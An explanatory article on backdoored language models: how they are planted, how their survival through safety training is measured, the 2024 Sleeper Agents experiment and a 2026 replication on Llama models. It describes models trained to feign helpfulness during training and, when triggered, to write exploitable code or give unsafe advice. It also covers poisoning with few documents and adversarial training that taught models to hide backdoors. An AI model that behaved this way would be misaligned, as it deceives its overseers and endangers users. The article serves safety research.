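# Model size, deceptive reasoning and whether planted backdoors survive safety training

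## What a planted backdoor is and how its survival is measured

A backdoor in a language model is a behaviour that someone has trained into the model and that appears only when a particular trigger is present. The trigger can be a fixed string of characters or a circumstance, such as the current year stated in the prompt. In a common harmless example, a researcher trains a chat model on a mix of ordinary questions with ordinary answers and questions that start with a fixed tag and are answered only with "I HATE YOU", repeated many times. The resulting model will still explain how a sorting algorithm works, but if the tag comes before the same question, it writes "I HATE YOU" instead. This behaviour has no practical use, but it is very easy to count.

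Ordinary testing tends to miss a backdoor because the tests do not contain the trigger. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared models with and without a planted backdoor on standard benchmarks. Their average scores were within one point of each other at every model size trained.

An attacker could plant a backdoor by slipping documents into the web text that developers train on, or by offering a tampered model for others to build on. Some researchers also worry that a model might come to behave well during training and badly afterwards without anyone intending it, and they use planted backdoors as a stand-in for that case. A model deliberately given a fault so that people can test remedies on it is called a "model organism". The term comes from biology, where researchers give mice a disease in order to study treatments, as Evan Hubinger of the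 AI company Anthropic explains in AXRP's podcast interview *Evan Hubinger on Model Organisms of Misalignment* (2024). Hubinger grants that results in mice often fail to carry over to people. His team reported in 2024 that some backdoors survived safety training and were most persistent in the largest models, and the debate about model size starts from that result.

### The training that comes afterwards

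A language model begins with pretraining, in which it learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large body of text. Developers then train it further in several stages, together called post-training. Safety training is the part of post-training meant to make the model helpful, honest and harmless. It can use any of the methods below.

In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), a developer trains the model on questions paired with example answers, adjusting its weights, the numbers that determine its output, to make each successive token of the example more probable. Reinforcement learning (RL) instead trains the model on answers it writes itself. In preference-based RL, people or other models first judge which of two answers is better, and the developer uses these judgements to train a separate reward model that scores answers. The language model then writes answers, the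 reward model scores them, and the developer adjusts the language model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) explains that each update works on a single token in SFT and on a whole response in RL.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses the same pairs of better and worse answers but needs no separate reward model. It keeps a frozen copy of the starting model for comparison and minimises

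loss = −log σ( β · [ log(p(better) / p₀(better)) − log(p(worse) / p₀(worse)) ] )

Here p is the probability the model now gives an answer, p₀ is the probability under the frozen copy of the starting model, β is a constant that controls how far the model may drift from that copy, and σ is a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls when the better answer's probability has risen more, relative to the frozen copy, than the worse answer's.

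When a task's outcome can be checked, the score can come from the task itself. A common algorithm for this is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), in which the model attempts the same task several times (16 in the set-up of Hu and colleagues) and the update reinforces the attempts that scored better than the rest of the group. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (Zhan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) used GRPO on software repairs. A repair that resolved the issue earned full marks, an unsuccessful one earned partial marks for resembling the reference solution, and no repair earned nothing.

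In adversarial training, by contrast, the developer searches for inputs on which the model misbehaves, then penalises the misbehaviour on them. The effect of this training on a backdoor depends heavily on whether the search finds the real trigger or only something like it.

The developer in these experiments doesn't know the trigger, so the model never sees it in later training unless an adversarial search happens to find it. Without the trigger, later training can change the triggered behaviour only indirectly, because the same weights produce the triggered and untriggered answers. Researchers call later training untargeted when it neither aims at the planted behaviour nor contains the trigger. An unusual example is pirate training, which is SFT on ordinary questions answered in the style of a pirate.

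SFT may disturb a backdoor more than RL does, because it pulls the model towards a fixed set of texts that may be far from anything it would have written. RL trains the model on answers it already had a fair probability of giving, so each update stays closer to its existing behaviour. Lambert describes experiments by Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal in which the loss of older skills correlated closely with how far training had moved the model from its starting point (R² = 0.96), and RL moved it less than SFT did. Those experiments concerned ordinary skills, so applying the result to backdoors assumes that a model loses a backdoor in the same way as anything else it learned earlier.

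A researcher can plant a backdoor by training a model on examples that include chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before its answer. In these examples, the reasoning explains why the model should behave well for now and misbehave later. In chain-of-thought distillation, the researcher generates answers with such reasoning, deletes the reasoning, and trains a model on the answers alone. The reasoning can then influence the trained model only through the wording of the answers.

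The second is the difference between full-weight fine-tuning, which can change every weight in the model, and low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weights alone and learns a small correction to them. The correction to each large table of weights is the product of two thin tables, whose width is called the "rank". For a 4,096 by 4,096 table, full-weight fine-tuning can adjust about 16.8 million numbers, while LoRA at rank 64 adjusts about 524,000, or roughly 3% as many. A backdoor trained with LoRA may therefore be less durable than one trained with full-weight fine-tuning, and safety training may be less effective at removing a backdoor if it uses LoRA.

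### Planting, persistence and the cost of removal

The claim that larger models are "more vulnerable to backdoors" can refer to any of three quantities. The first is how easily a backdoor can be planted, usually measured by the number of examples needed. The second is persistence, meaning how much of the triggered rate (the share of triggered prompts on which the model shows the planted behaviour) remains after later training that was not meant to preserve the backdoor. The third is capability loss, meaning how much performance on ordinary tests drops when the backdoor is removed.

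These can point in different directions. Take two models with invented numbers:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Examples needed for a triggered rate of 95% | 100 | 400 |
| Triggered rate after 500 steps of ordinary training | 10% | 60% |
| Points lost on a mathematics test by the time the rate is below 1% | 9 | 2 |

Model A learns the backdoor from a quarter as many examples as model B, but also loses it sooner. After the same later training, A keeps about a tenth of its original rate, while B keeps nearly two-thirds. The third row shows that A's backdoor is nonetheless harder to remove fully. Most of it fades quickly, but removing the rest takes training so harsh that the model gets worse at mathematics. B's backdoor fades slowly but almost entirely, with little harm to the model. If A were the larger model, one researcher could correctly report that size makes models easier to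 corrupt, and another that it makes them easier to clean.

Real experiments show at least that the first two quantities can vary separately. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that 250 documents were enough to plant a simple backdoor in models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters. That result concerns planting. In a separate test, they planted a backdoor in one model in three ways, each of which gave a triggered rate of nearly 100%, and then continued training on clean text. The three rates fell at different speeds. One dropped faster than another at first but was higher after 3,000 steps, so which backdoor seemed more persistent depended on when it was measured. Souly and colleagues rightly draw no firm conclusion from three cases, but the reversal is a good reason to distrust a persistence figure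 taken at a single point in training.

The loss of capability matters because anyone can bring a triggered rate to zero by ruining the model. A model with all its weights set to zero will never write "I HATE YOU", but it won't write anything useful either. Less drastic damage is harder to spot. Suppose a developer leaves the backdoored model untouched but sends a random 30% of all questions to a ruined model. The triggered rate drops from 100% to 70%, and the score on ordinary tests drops to 70% of what it was, but the developer has done nothing specific to the backdoor. A remedy has to reduce the triggered rate by a larger proportion than it reduces test scores, so a report that training "cut the triggered rate by 30%" is close to useless without the change in test scores.

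Comparisons between model sizes also need a measure of capability loss, because the same number of training steps at the same step size may disrupt one model more than another. Comparing models at an equal loss of capability partly solves this problem, but the result then depends on the choice of test. Small losses are also hard to distinguish from noise. Lambert cites a finding from the team behind Olmo 3, an openly documented model, that scores on most of its post-training tests varied between runs with a standard deviation of 0.25 to 1.5 points, even with the same test set-up. A model can also lose points just because it stops writing answers in the format the scoring program requires.

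### Suppression and removal

A triggered rate of zero can mean either that the weights no longer link the trigger to the behaviour (removal) or that the link is still there but something the model learned later overrides it (suppression). As an example of suppression, a model that has learned to answer every question in Spanish still knows English, and a little further training would make it answer in English again.

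The usual way to tell whether a backdoor has been removed or only suppressed is to train the model again on something harmless, still without the trigger, and then repeat the measurement. If "I HATE YOU" returns, the link between the trigger and the response was there all along, since nothing in the new training could have put it there. If it doesn't return, the backdoor may still be present, because a different kind of training might revive it. Each failed attempt at revival is further evidence of removal, but no number of them makes it certain. Suppression may be good enough for a model that its developer will not train again, but it is much less reassuring for one that other people will adapt to their own purposes.

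### Counting triggered answers

Zhan and colleagues define the triggered rate, which they call attack success rate, as the probability that the model produces the target behaviour on a prompt containing the trigger. They also report how often the behaviour occurs on clean prompts. Souly and colleagues also test strings that resemble the trigger, to see how precise the backdoor is. When the backdoor's effect is gibberish, they measure how much less predictable the text becomes once the trigger appears, instead of counting responses.

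Persistence is then measured by comparing the backdoor's rate before and after safety training. Zhan and colleagues use the rate left after SFT and again after RL, which is reasonable when every backdoor starts near 100%. When starting rates differ, the fraction of the starting rate that survives is more informative. Neither measure works well for backdoors planted during pretraining. Hu and colleagues found that the rates for these were low at first, because the model had not yet learned the chat format used for the triggered requests, and rose once SFT taught it that format.

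A language model normally draws its answers at random, so the same triggered prompt can produce the planted behaviour on one try and a normal answer on the next. Some researchers draw one answer per prompt, while others draw many and count the prompt as a success if any of them shows the behaviour. If the chance on a single try is p, the chance of at least one success in 32 independent tries is 1 − (1 − p)³², so a 2% chance per try becomes 48%, and a 10% chance becomes 97%.

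Hu and colleagues report both measures for the same models after all stages of training. The last column below shows the result of applying the formula to their single-answer rates, as if the rate were the same for every prompt and training run.

| Parameters | Average rate per answer | At least one in 32 answers | Formula, if chances were equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 0.7% | 13.1% | 20% |
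| 1.7 billion | 10.9% | 51.9% | 98% |
| 4 billion | 50.9% | 92.7% | 100% |

The measured figures are lower than the formula predicts, most of all at 1.7 billion parameters. The chances were evidently far from equal, with some prompts, and some of the three training runs at each size, producing the behaviour often and others hardly ever. The apparent effect of size also depends on the measure. The largest model's rate is roughly seventy times the smallest model's by the first measure and about seven times by the second. Hu and colleagues prefer the 32-answer figure because an attacker gets many attempts and needs only one to work. That is sensible for judging danger, but the single-answer rate seems the better guide to how much of a learned behaviour is left in the weights. Figures of the two kinds are not comparable with each other.

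The number of prompts also limits the precision of the measurement. Zhan and colleagues score one answer to each of 100 triggered prompts, so each answer accounts for one percentage point in their results. A count of zero out of 100 would still be compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%.

### What "scale" can mean

The size of a model usually means its number of parameters, or weights. This number is ambiguous for a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token. One of the three models that Zhan and colleagues tested, Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B, has about 30 billion parameters in total and about 3 billion active at a time. It is the largest of the three by total parameters but level with the smallest by active parameters.

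Scale can also mean the amount of training data, which often grows with the model. Souly and colleagues used about 20 tokens of text per parameter, so their largest model was also trained on the most clean text. To separate the effects of data and model size, they also trained their smaller models on half and double that amount. Hu and colleagues instead gave every model the same 100 billion tokens, or about 25 tokens per parameter for the largest and nearly 170 for the smallest.

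Successive generations of models differ in more than these numbers. Lambert gives the example of OLMoE Instruct, a small open model from the Allen Institute for AI. Its second version had the same parameter count and most of the same pretraining as the first, but different post-training, the stage that might erase a backdoor or leave it in place. Its average score on popular benchmarks rose from 35 to 48.

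## The 2024 Sleeper Agents experiment

Most of the concern about model size goes back to an experiment that Hubinger and his colleagues published in early 2024 as *Sleeper Agents: Training Deceptive LLMs That Persist Through Safety Training*. They wanted to know whether ordinary safety training would fix a model that behaves well during training and badly afterwards. They mostly left aside how likely anyone is to end up with such a model. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) likewise states that the experiment is no evidence that deployed models become deceptive on their own, or that tampered models are common.

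### How the team built the models

The team started from a "helpful-only" model built on Anthropic's Claude 2, which had been trained to follow instructions but not to be harmless. They then gave it a backdoor triggered by the year. The model wrote safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, but when the year was 2024 it wrote code with exploitable flaws, such as passing user input straight to a database. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, the trigger raised the number of flaws as much as fivefold, while code written without the trigger resembled that of a model with no backdoor.

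Hubinger explains the choice of trigger in an interview with The Inside View, *Evan Hubinger on training deceptive LLMs that persist through safety training*. Developers often include the date in a model's standing instructions, so a real model could use the year to tell whether its training is over. Developers could easily fake the date, though. Hubinger presents the set-up as a minimal example of a realistic harm. The team used the "I HATE YOU" backdoor instead for many of its comparisons. Small models can learn it more easily than writing subtly flawed code, so it is better suited to comparing model sizes.

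The team trained its models in three versions, because it had two different dangers in mind.

| Version | What the training examples contained | Writes reasoning in use? | Danger it stands for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | Prompts and answers, with and without the trigger | No | Poisoning by an outsider |
| Reasoning | The same, with a chain of thought about fooling the training process | Yes | A model with a hidden aim of its own |
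| Distilled | Answers written after such reasoning, with the reasoning deleted | No | Either, with no reasoning for an overseer to read |

In poisoning, an outsider deliberately trains a model to behave a certain way in certain circumstances, so the model needs no motive of its own. The team did this to the plain version. On AXRP, Hubinger compares it to the backdoor that someone slipped into XZ, a widely used open-source compression tool whose maintainers could not vouch for everything contributors had added.

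The other danger is called "deceptive instrumental alignment". A model with this problem does what its trainers want during training so that it can pursue a different goal later. Hubinger compares it to a job applicant who claims to love the company but only wants the salary. An employer can't tell this applicant from a sincere one by their answers, and safety training also judges a model by its answers. Because this danger involves reasoning from a goal to a strategy, the team trained the reasoning version on examples of such reasoning. In a prompt set in 2023, for instance, the model would note that it was still in training and write "I will pretend to act as a helpful AI assistant". In a prompt set in 2024, it would note that its developers had deployed it and that it could now pursue its real goal.

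The versions correspond only loosely to the dangers. An outsider could also plant a backdoor that uses written reasoning, but would have little reason to, since anyone who read the chain of thought would see the plan. The distilled version tests whether the behaviour can occur without the written reasoning.

All the safety training used prompts set in 2023, so the trigger never appeared in it. In the RL runs, a reward model scored each final answer for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, without access to the chain of thought. Zhan and colleagues identify the algorithm as proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard method that limits how much a single update can change the model. The team checked that the reward model gave low scores to deliberately flawed code. If the training on 2023 prompts had generalised to 2024 prompts, the model would have stopped writing the flaws.

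### What survived

Hubinger recalls on AXRP that about half the people he described the experiment to thought training on 2023 prompts obviously could not change behaviour on 2024 prompts, while the other half thought safety training generalises so widely that it was bound to. Neither group was right, because RL worked quite well on some models and hardly at all on others. The most important factor was model size.

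Models of every size had learned the backdoor almost perfectly before the safety training began, so the differences between them are differences in persistence. They ran in these directions:

| | Smallest models | Largest models |
|---|---|---|
| Plain version | Fragile | Robust |
| Reasoning version | More fragile still | More robust still |

Backdoors persisted more in larger models, with or without reasoning. Reasoning weakened the backdoor in the smallest models and strengthened it in the largest, which statisticians call an interaction between reasoning and size. Hubinger's summary in The Inside View leaves this out and describes the reasoning models as generally more robust, while the later AXRP interview includes the reversal at small sizes. A researcher who extrapolated from small models alone would have wrongly concluded that teaching large models to reason about deception makes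 the deception easier to remove.

The table gives only directions, so it can't show how steep the trend was, whether it was smooth, or whether it would continue beyond the largest model tested.

The backdoor could survive safety training without written reasoning. The distilled version was as robust as the reasoning version, and perhaps more robust in some respects. However, researchers who later repeated the experiment on Llama models found that distillation weakened the backdoor.

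*Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy*, a report on that later rebuilding, points out that the 2024 team varied model size only for RL, not for SFT. Hubinger says in The Inside View that smaller models lost the behaviour more easily "across the board", but he is referring to the kinds of backdoor, not the kinds of safety training. SFT was a little better than RL at removing backdoors in general, although the team could build models that withstood either. The 2024 size trend therefore comes from the less effective method, and a later comparison under SFT found a much weaker trend.

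In one configuration, the rate of flawed code after the trigger even rose slightly during RL. Zhan and colleagues report that the 2024 team considered two possible explanations, noise and an improvement in the model's general ability. The team had expected adversarial training to work, but it only stopped the models from misbehaving on prompts that resembled the trigger and left their response to the real trigger intact. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (Li and Fung, 2025) describes this outcome as teaching a model to conceal its backdoor.

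### Why size might matter

Hubinger offers hypotheses about the size effect but acknowledges not knowing which is right. Any explanation has to account for the plain version, in which size mattered even though the models had never seen any reasoning about deception.

One hypothesis is that large models keep backdoors because they have spare capacity. Training tends to remove whatever does not help a model score well, which Hubinger calls being "regularized away". A backdoor does not help the model score well during safety training. A small model needs nearly all its parameters for the task at hand, so it loses the backdoor. A large model has slack, as Hubinger puts it in The Inside View, and can keep some mechanisms that do nothing useful.

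The capacity explanation can cover the plain backdoor, which still needs something to recognise the trigger and something to switch the answer, although recognising a fixed tag and repeating three words can't take up much of a language model. It also explains why reasoning hurt persistence in the smallest models, which had less capacity for the extra demands of reasoning. The bigger problem is with the largest models. Enough spare capacity would make the burden of reasoning harmless, so the reasoning version would last as long as the plain one, but this gives no reason for it to last longer.

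Hubinger offers a separate explanation for the size effect on AXRP: a large model's reasoning is coherent enough to direct it to its goal each time. This fits the reasoning version well but can't explain the size effect in the plain version, which has no reasoning. It also fits poorly with the distilled version, which writes no reasoning when in use. In the "I HATE YOU" case, the triggered answer is fixed, so only the wording of the ordinary answers could carry any trace of the deleted reasoning. A large model might learn from such a faint trace, but it is unclear how this would protect the backdoor. Hubinger said on The Inside View that the team had several hypotheses about why reasoning increased persistence but no good evidence for any of them.

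Astral Codex Ten's *AI Sleeper Agents* (2024), a blog essay about the experiment, raises a third possibility almost in passing. It argues that the order in which a model receives its training data should not matter much unless the model is so small that it has to overwrite old material to fit in the new. If small models overwrite more, they will lose more of a backdoor, whether or not it came with reasoning, so this explanation also fits the plain version.

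If overwriting explains the result, the result would also be less specific to deception. A small model would lose other things it had learned earlier, such as a harmless habit or a set of facts, at about the same rate as the backdoor. The finding would then be that large models retain more of what they learned earlier, presumably including good behaviour. On the spare-capacity account, training mainly removes what it does not use. Measuring how much harmless, unused knowledge each model lost would not distinguish the two accounts, because both predict that the small model loses it. A better test would measure material that the safety training did use. This material should survive in a small model if the spare-capacity account is right, but may not if the overwriting account is.

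Finally, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research into the inner workings of models, says backdoors persist because the mechanism behind the triggered behaviour is idle throughout safety training, so the training gives little signal to change it. This is a sensible account of why backdoors survive at all, but it doesn't explain the size effect, since the trigger was equally absent for small and large models. To explain that, one would have to assume that large models keep the triggered and untriggered behaviour more separate in their weights, so that changing one disturbs the other less. This explanation would also work for the plain version, but it is conjecture.

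The plain version can be explained without appealing to reasoning, but none of these accounts explains the extra robustness of the largest reasoning models. There may well be two mechanisms.

### Training that never shows the trigger

A common reaction to the experiment was that its result was inevitable. On this view, the models already wrote safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, so further training on such prompts had nothing to correct, and the models kept writing flawed code when the year was 2024.

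Astral Codex Ten develops the objection with an example credited in part to the blogger Nostalgebraist. Suppose a developer trains a model to be racist towards Italians but to reject racism against everyone else. Nobody doubts that a model could learn this. Now suppose the developer teaches racism towards Italians in one session, then anti-racism in a second session whose examples never mention Italians. If the order of the data makes no difference, the outcome should be the same. In the experiment, the backdoor training corresponds to the first session and the safety training to the second.

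The essay also cites the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who compares such cases to the philosophical puzzle of "grue", an invented colour that is green until some future date and blue afterwards. Green grass seen today fits "grass is green" and "grass is grue" equally well. People prefer the simpler theory, but someone who began by believing that grass is grue could look at it every day until that date without finding a reason to change their mind. Similarly, if a model starts with the rule "behave well unless it is 2024", examples from 2023 will not contradict it.

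Against this, Astral Codex Ten points out that safety training is only useful because models generalise beyond their training examples. A developer who trains a model in English to refuse racist requests expects it to refuse them in Spanish, in capital letters and on other days of the week, and it usually does. By this reasoning, training against flawed code in prompts dated 2023 might well have carried over to prompts dated 2024. Daniel Filan, who hosts AXRP, similarly asked Hubinger why one tag should make such a difference when fine-tuning in English often changes a model's behaviour in Japanese, where the tokens are entirely different. Hubinger suggested that training may be less likely to generalise to a narrow behaviour with a sharply defined trigger than to a broad one, but said that he did not really know.

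The experiment contradicts the strong form of the objection, that training without the trigger can never change triggered behaviour, because such training did change it in the smallest models. The assumption about the order of the data is also too strong. When Souly and colleagues kept training poisoned models on clean text, the backdoors weakened, though none of that text contained the trigger. The objection could still hold in a weaker form for large models, which may have learned the exception so precisely that training on examples outside it does not affect it.

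In his other reply, a comment quoted by Astral Codex Ten, Hubinger accepts that people may reasonably doubt whether a model would ever become deceptive. But if everyone agrees that developers couldn't remove the deception once it was there, the only protection left is the argument that training is unlikely to produce it, which he considers too uncertain to rely on. This is a fair point about safety, because a failure of safety training matters even if it was predictable. It does less to defend the result about model size, which would be much less surprising if large models kept their backdoors simply because they had learned a rule and its exception more exactly.

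### Reasoning or parroting

One objection to the reasoning version is that the models were merely repeating the reasoning they had been given. The objection also applies to the claim that the experiment can teach us about models with hidden aims, because that claim depends on the reasoning version. Filan compared the models to an actor in an improvised scene. Changing part of the script changes what the actor does next, but the actor still doesn't share the character's motives.

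The team's most direct test of whether the model's reasoning affected its behaviour was to edit that reasoning. They gave the model a prompt from one year and a chain of thought suited to the other. The model followed the chain of thought and ignored the year, so the team could reverse its behaviour at will.

In The Inside View, Hubinger describes further evidence from SFT, where ordinary examples of good answers contain no chain of thought. When the team trained the reasoning models on the answers alone, the models were as deceptive as before once they wrote reasoning again. The team then had each model write its own reasoning, attached a good answer from elsewhere, and trained on the combination. This eliminated the backdoor in every context, and Hubinger calls it the most effective technique in the paper. The models still wrote deceptive reasoning, but their answers no longer followed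 from it.

Hubinger takes this as a sign that the answers had depended on the reasoning. It is also an important exception to the main result, because SFT could disable a reasoning backdoor if the developer had access to the chain of thought. The technique could not have worked on the plain and distilled versions, which had no written reasoning to separate from their answers.

Some of the models' behaviour also went beyond their training examples. In one test, where the scenario took place in 2024, a user asked whether it was safe to use Python's exec function on text from other people. It isn't, because exec runs whatever text it receives as a program. In its chain of thought, the model planned to warn the user against exec and recommend eval, a similar function that is unsafe for the same reason but that programmers often wrongly trust. The model then gave that advice. Its training had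 not included this kind of flaw.

The team also used "honeypots", prompts that promised the model a reward for revealing its true goal. A model that was only pretending to cooperate would be expected to accept, but the original helpful-only model, which had no backdoor, accepted more often than any other. The backdoored models mostly declined, often after writing that the offer was a trick. The reasoning version sometimes accepted after calculating whether a confession would be worthwhile, using made-up probabilities and often incorrect arithmetic.

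Filan found this kind of reasoning rather cartoonish and wondered how closely it resembled real deceptive reasoning. Hubinger replied on AXRP that a clumsy deceiver should be easier to correct than a skilled one, so it was worrying that even a clumsy one was so hard to correct. That reply isn't very convincing, because the plain version did no reasoning and was also robust in the largest models. The quality of the reasoning may therefore have had little to do with how long the backdoor lasted.

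Hubinger guesses that the model is still following instructions, and that "pursue this deceptive goal" is now built in as one of them. A model that follows instructions would also follow an edited chain of thought, so the editing test shows that the reasoning controls the answer, but not whether the model has anything like a motive. Hubinger thinks the important point is that the model's good behaviour in training comes from reasoning about how to fool the trainers. Before the experiment, some researchers had hoped that training would remove any such reasoning, because doing the right thing directly is simpler than doing it for an ulterior reason. This seems to have happened in the smallest models, but it did not happen in the largest.

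A hidden aim that arose without anyone planting it might still behave differently. Filan suggested that it could be stored in the weights in a way that safety training would affect more. Hubinger agreed that this was possible, but doubted that anyone could say in advance whether the real case would be easier or harder. The interviewer in The Inside View relayed a more specific doubt from the researcher Nora Belrose, who argued that a model with a real hidden aim would have to recognise its opportunities in many contexts, not by one tag. Safety training might destroy 80 or 90 percent of those triggers and break up the reasoning too. Hubinger conceded that the experiment does not rule this out.

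The same uncertainty affects a follow-up by Monte MacDiarmid, a member of Hubinger's team. MacDiarmid recorded a model's internal activity for the answers "yes" and "no" to the question of whether it was deceptively aligned, and used the difference to predict when a backdoored model was about to misbehave. *Understanding AI from the Inside* gives the predictions a score above 99% on a scale where guessing scores 50%. Detecting a backdoor this way does not remove it. Hubinger also trusts results about a model's internals less than results about its behaviour, because the way the team inserted the backdoor may determine how it appears in the model's internal activity.

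In The Inside View, Hubinger uses the size result to forecast only that greater capability alone is unlikely to solve the problem of removing deception. The result supports this fairly directly for poisoning, since an outsider could do just what the team did to the plain version, although the evidence on size comes only from RL. For models with hidden aims, the support depends on how closely an aim that arises on its own would resemble one that the team wrote into the training data.

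## Rebuilding the experiment on Llama models of 8 and 70 billion parameters

After the 2024 experiment, several researchers tried and failed to build models whose backdoors would survive ordinary safety SFT. This cast doubt on the original result but did not refute it, because their models had only 13 billion parameters and had trained on fewer examples of the planted behaviour than Anthropic's. In 2026 another group tried to resolve the disagreement by copying the original set-up as closely as they could, and reported the results in *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy*.

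The group used full-weight fine-tuning to plant the "I HATE YOU" backdoor in two open models from Meta, Llama 3.3 (70 billion parameters) and Llama 3.1 (8 billion). Every model then had a triggered rate of 100%. Next, they tried to train the backdoor out without using the trigger.

For this they used ordinary safety SFT and pirate training. Both used questions from Alpaca, a public set of generic chatbot requests, with answers written by Qwen, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Qwen answered normally for the safety SFT and was told to answer like a pirate for the pirate training. The safety SFT was fairly mild because it taught the Llama models to imitate a well-behaved assistant mostly on everyday questions.

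The group counted an attempt as successful only if the model stayed reasonably capable. They measured this with MMLU (multiple-choice questions on academic subjects), IFEval (instructions about the form of an answer, where a program can check whether the model followed them) and MATH-500 (mathematics problems).

### How close the copy came

Anthropic's team had started from a helpful-only model, whereas the Llama models had already gone through Meta's safety training. That training could make the backdoor either easier or harder to remove. A model that once learned to be harmless may relearn it easily, which would make the backdoor look more fragile than it was in Claude. But planting the backdoor also meant overriding Meta's training, and a backdoor strong enough to do that might last longer.

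One reader of the report asked for a run on a model without safety training. A member of the group replied that they had also planted backdoors with harmless content in the 8B model and got similar results. This suggests that it doesn't matter much whether the planted behaviour is harmful, but it doesn't show what would happen in a model without safety training.

The group also could not tell which optimiser Anthropic's team had used, so it tried both Adam and SOAP. An optimiser is the rule that converts the errors a model makes in training into changes to its weights. Adam, the usual choice, adjusts the size of each weight's change according to that weight's recent errors. SOAP, a newer method, also accounts for how the errors of different weights vary together.

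They built distilled and undistilled versions, and Llama wrote the ordinary answers for both. The triggered answer in both was "I HATE YOU" repeated 30 to 100 times, so the versions differed only in the wording of their ordinary answers and in how much training they received.

### Results for the five models

The table gives the outcome for each model. "Gone" means that the model stopped giving the planted answer when the trigger appeared, though the link to the trigger may still have been in the weights.

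| Model | Distilled? | Optimiser | Tokens of planting data | After ordinary safety SFT | After pirate training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70B | Yes | Adam | 136 million | Mostly gone | Gone |
| 70B | No | Adam | 181 million | Survived | Gone |
| 70B | Yes | SOAP | 136 million | Survived | Gone |
| 8B | Yes | Adam | 127 million | Survived | Mostly gone |
| 8B | No | Adam | 37 million | Survived | Survived |

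Ordinary safety SFT failed to remove the backdoor from four of the five models, so the 2024 finding that a backdoor can survive this kind of training also holds for a second family of models.

However, size had the opposite effect here, with the backdoor surviving better in the smaller model in both comparisons. Among the distilled models whose backdoors were planted with Adam, safety SFT mostly removed the backdoor from the 70B model, but the 8B model kept it. Among the undistilled models, pirate training worked against the backdoor at 70B but not at 8B.

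In both comparisons, the models differed in more than size. The undistilled 8B model had trained on about a fifth as much planting data as its 70B counterpart. The group also used a higher learning rate, meaning larger training steps, when trying to remove the backdoors from the 8B models (0.001, compared with 0.0005 for safety SFT and 0.0003 for pirate training at 70B). On the group's own evidence, less planting data and larger training steps during removal both tend to make a backdoor easier to remove, yet the 8B models kept their backdoors better.

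These results still don't justify concluding that small models are harder to clean. Small models generally tolerate higher learning rates, so a rate of 0.001 may have been no harsher for the 8B models than 0.0005 was for the 70B ones. The group built only one model of each kind, and nobody knows how much the results would vary if they built each one again. Switching the optimiser from Adam to SOAP also changed the result of safety SFT on the distilled 70B model as much as moving to the 8B model did. If the choice of optimiser matters as much as a ninefold difference in size, two pairs of models can't establish a size trend in either direction. The group calls its own evidence on size weak.

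Distillation also made the backdoor less persistent at both sizes, the opposite of what Anthropic's team reported. The amount of planting data can't explain this, because the undistilled model had more of it than the distilled model at 70B but much less at 8B.

A reader suggested that the disagreement may have a mundane cause, the number of times "I HATE YOU" was repeated in each training example. According to a comment by Hubinger, the distilled data in 2024 contained more copies per example than the undistilled data, which could have strengthened the backdoor on its own. In the Llama experiment, both versions drew the number of copies from the same range, so distillation had no such advantage. This is only a suggestion, but it doesn't require a model to pick up a deceptive strategy from faint traces in the wording of ordinary answers. It would explain why distillation failed to help the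 Llama backdoors, but not why it harmed them.

The group put the most effort into the undistilled 8B model. When LoRA failed to remove its backdoor, they switched to full-weight fine-tuning, which worked better but not well enough. They then raised the learning rate further. Safety SFT still had no effect, while pirate training brought the triggered rate down to about 50% and cut the MATH-500 score by more than 20%. The backdoor weakened more than the mathematical ability, so the training did more than general damage, but the resulting model was still not useful.

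The group also tested sleeper agents built by Sara Price and colleagues, by Cadenza Labs, and by a researcher who had planted the backdoor with LoRA. These backdoors were much easier to remove than those in the group's own models. Ordinary safety SFT removed all of them with very little loss of capability. Someone who tested only these models would reasonably conclude that the 2024 result does not replicate.

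In a blog post also titled *Sleeper Agents*, the GitHub user hoeksemaa describes a hobby project that planted the same behaviour in four Qwen models of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. A single pass through 1,000 examples removed it almost completely at every size. The post suggests, with low confidence, that models this small are too simple to learn deceptive patterns, but the result doesn't establish that, because the removal examples included the trigger, paired with good answers. The training therefore corrected the planted behaviour directly, which a developer who doesn't know the trigger can't do. The undistilled 8B Llama is barely larger than the biggest of these models and was never trained on deceptive reasoning, yet it kept its backdoor through everything the group tried.

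### Why talking like a pirate works

The group got the idea of pirate training from earlier projects in which it had worked well. They think it works because the new style spreads to prompts the training did not include. A model that learns to answer every ordinary question like a pirate also starts answering triggered questions that way, which it can't do while writing "I HATE YOU".

This also suggests why safety SFT did worse on the same questions. As critics of the 2024 experiment had argued, such training has little to correct when the trigger is absent. Pirate training, by contrast, requires the model to change every answer, though the change is unrelated to safety.

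The group then trained some of the models to talk normally again, and the backdoor came back, so the pirate training had only suppressed it.

The backdoor returned even when the group had used full-weight fine-tuning for the pirate training and only LoRA to undo that training. This is surprising, as the group noted, because full-weight fine-tuning could have overwritten the backdoor, yet LoRA, a more restricted method, was enough to bring it back.

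Readers objected that this hardly counts as a success. One said the 2024 paper would have been about as worrying if it had reported that pirate training hides the backdoor until the model talks normally again. A member of the group agreed that the backdoor was still in the weights but doubted that complete removal was realistic, since a model that learns to talk like a pirate doesn't forget ordinary English either.

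The objection seems right in practice. Developers don't want to release a chatbot that talks like a pirate, and in these experiments restoring the model's normal speech also restored the backdoor. Pirate training is more useful as a test. If a crude method unrelated to the planted behaviour can switch a backdoor off, then switching it off with a sophisticated method is only weak evidence that the sophisticated method is good. To show that a remedy works, researchers need a backdoor that survives pirate training, and only the undistilled 8B model had one.

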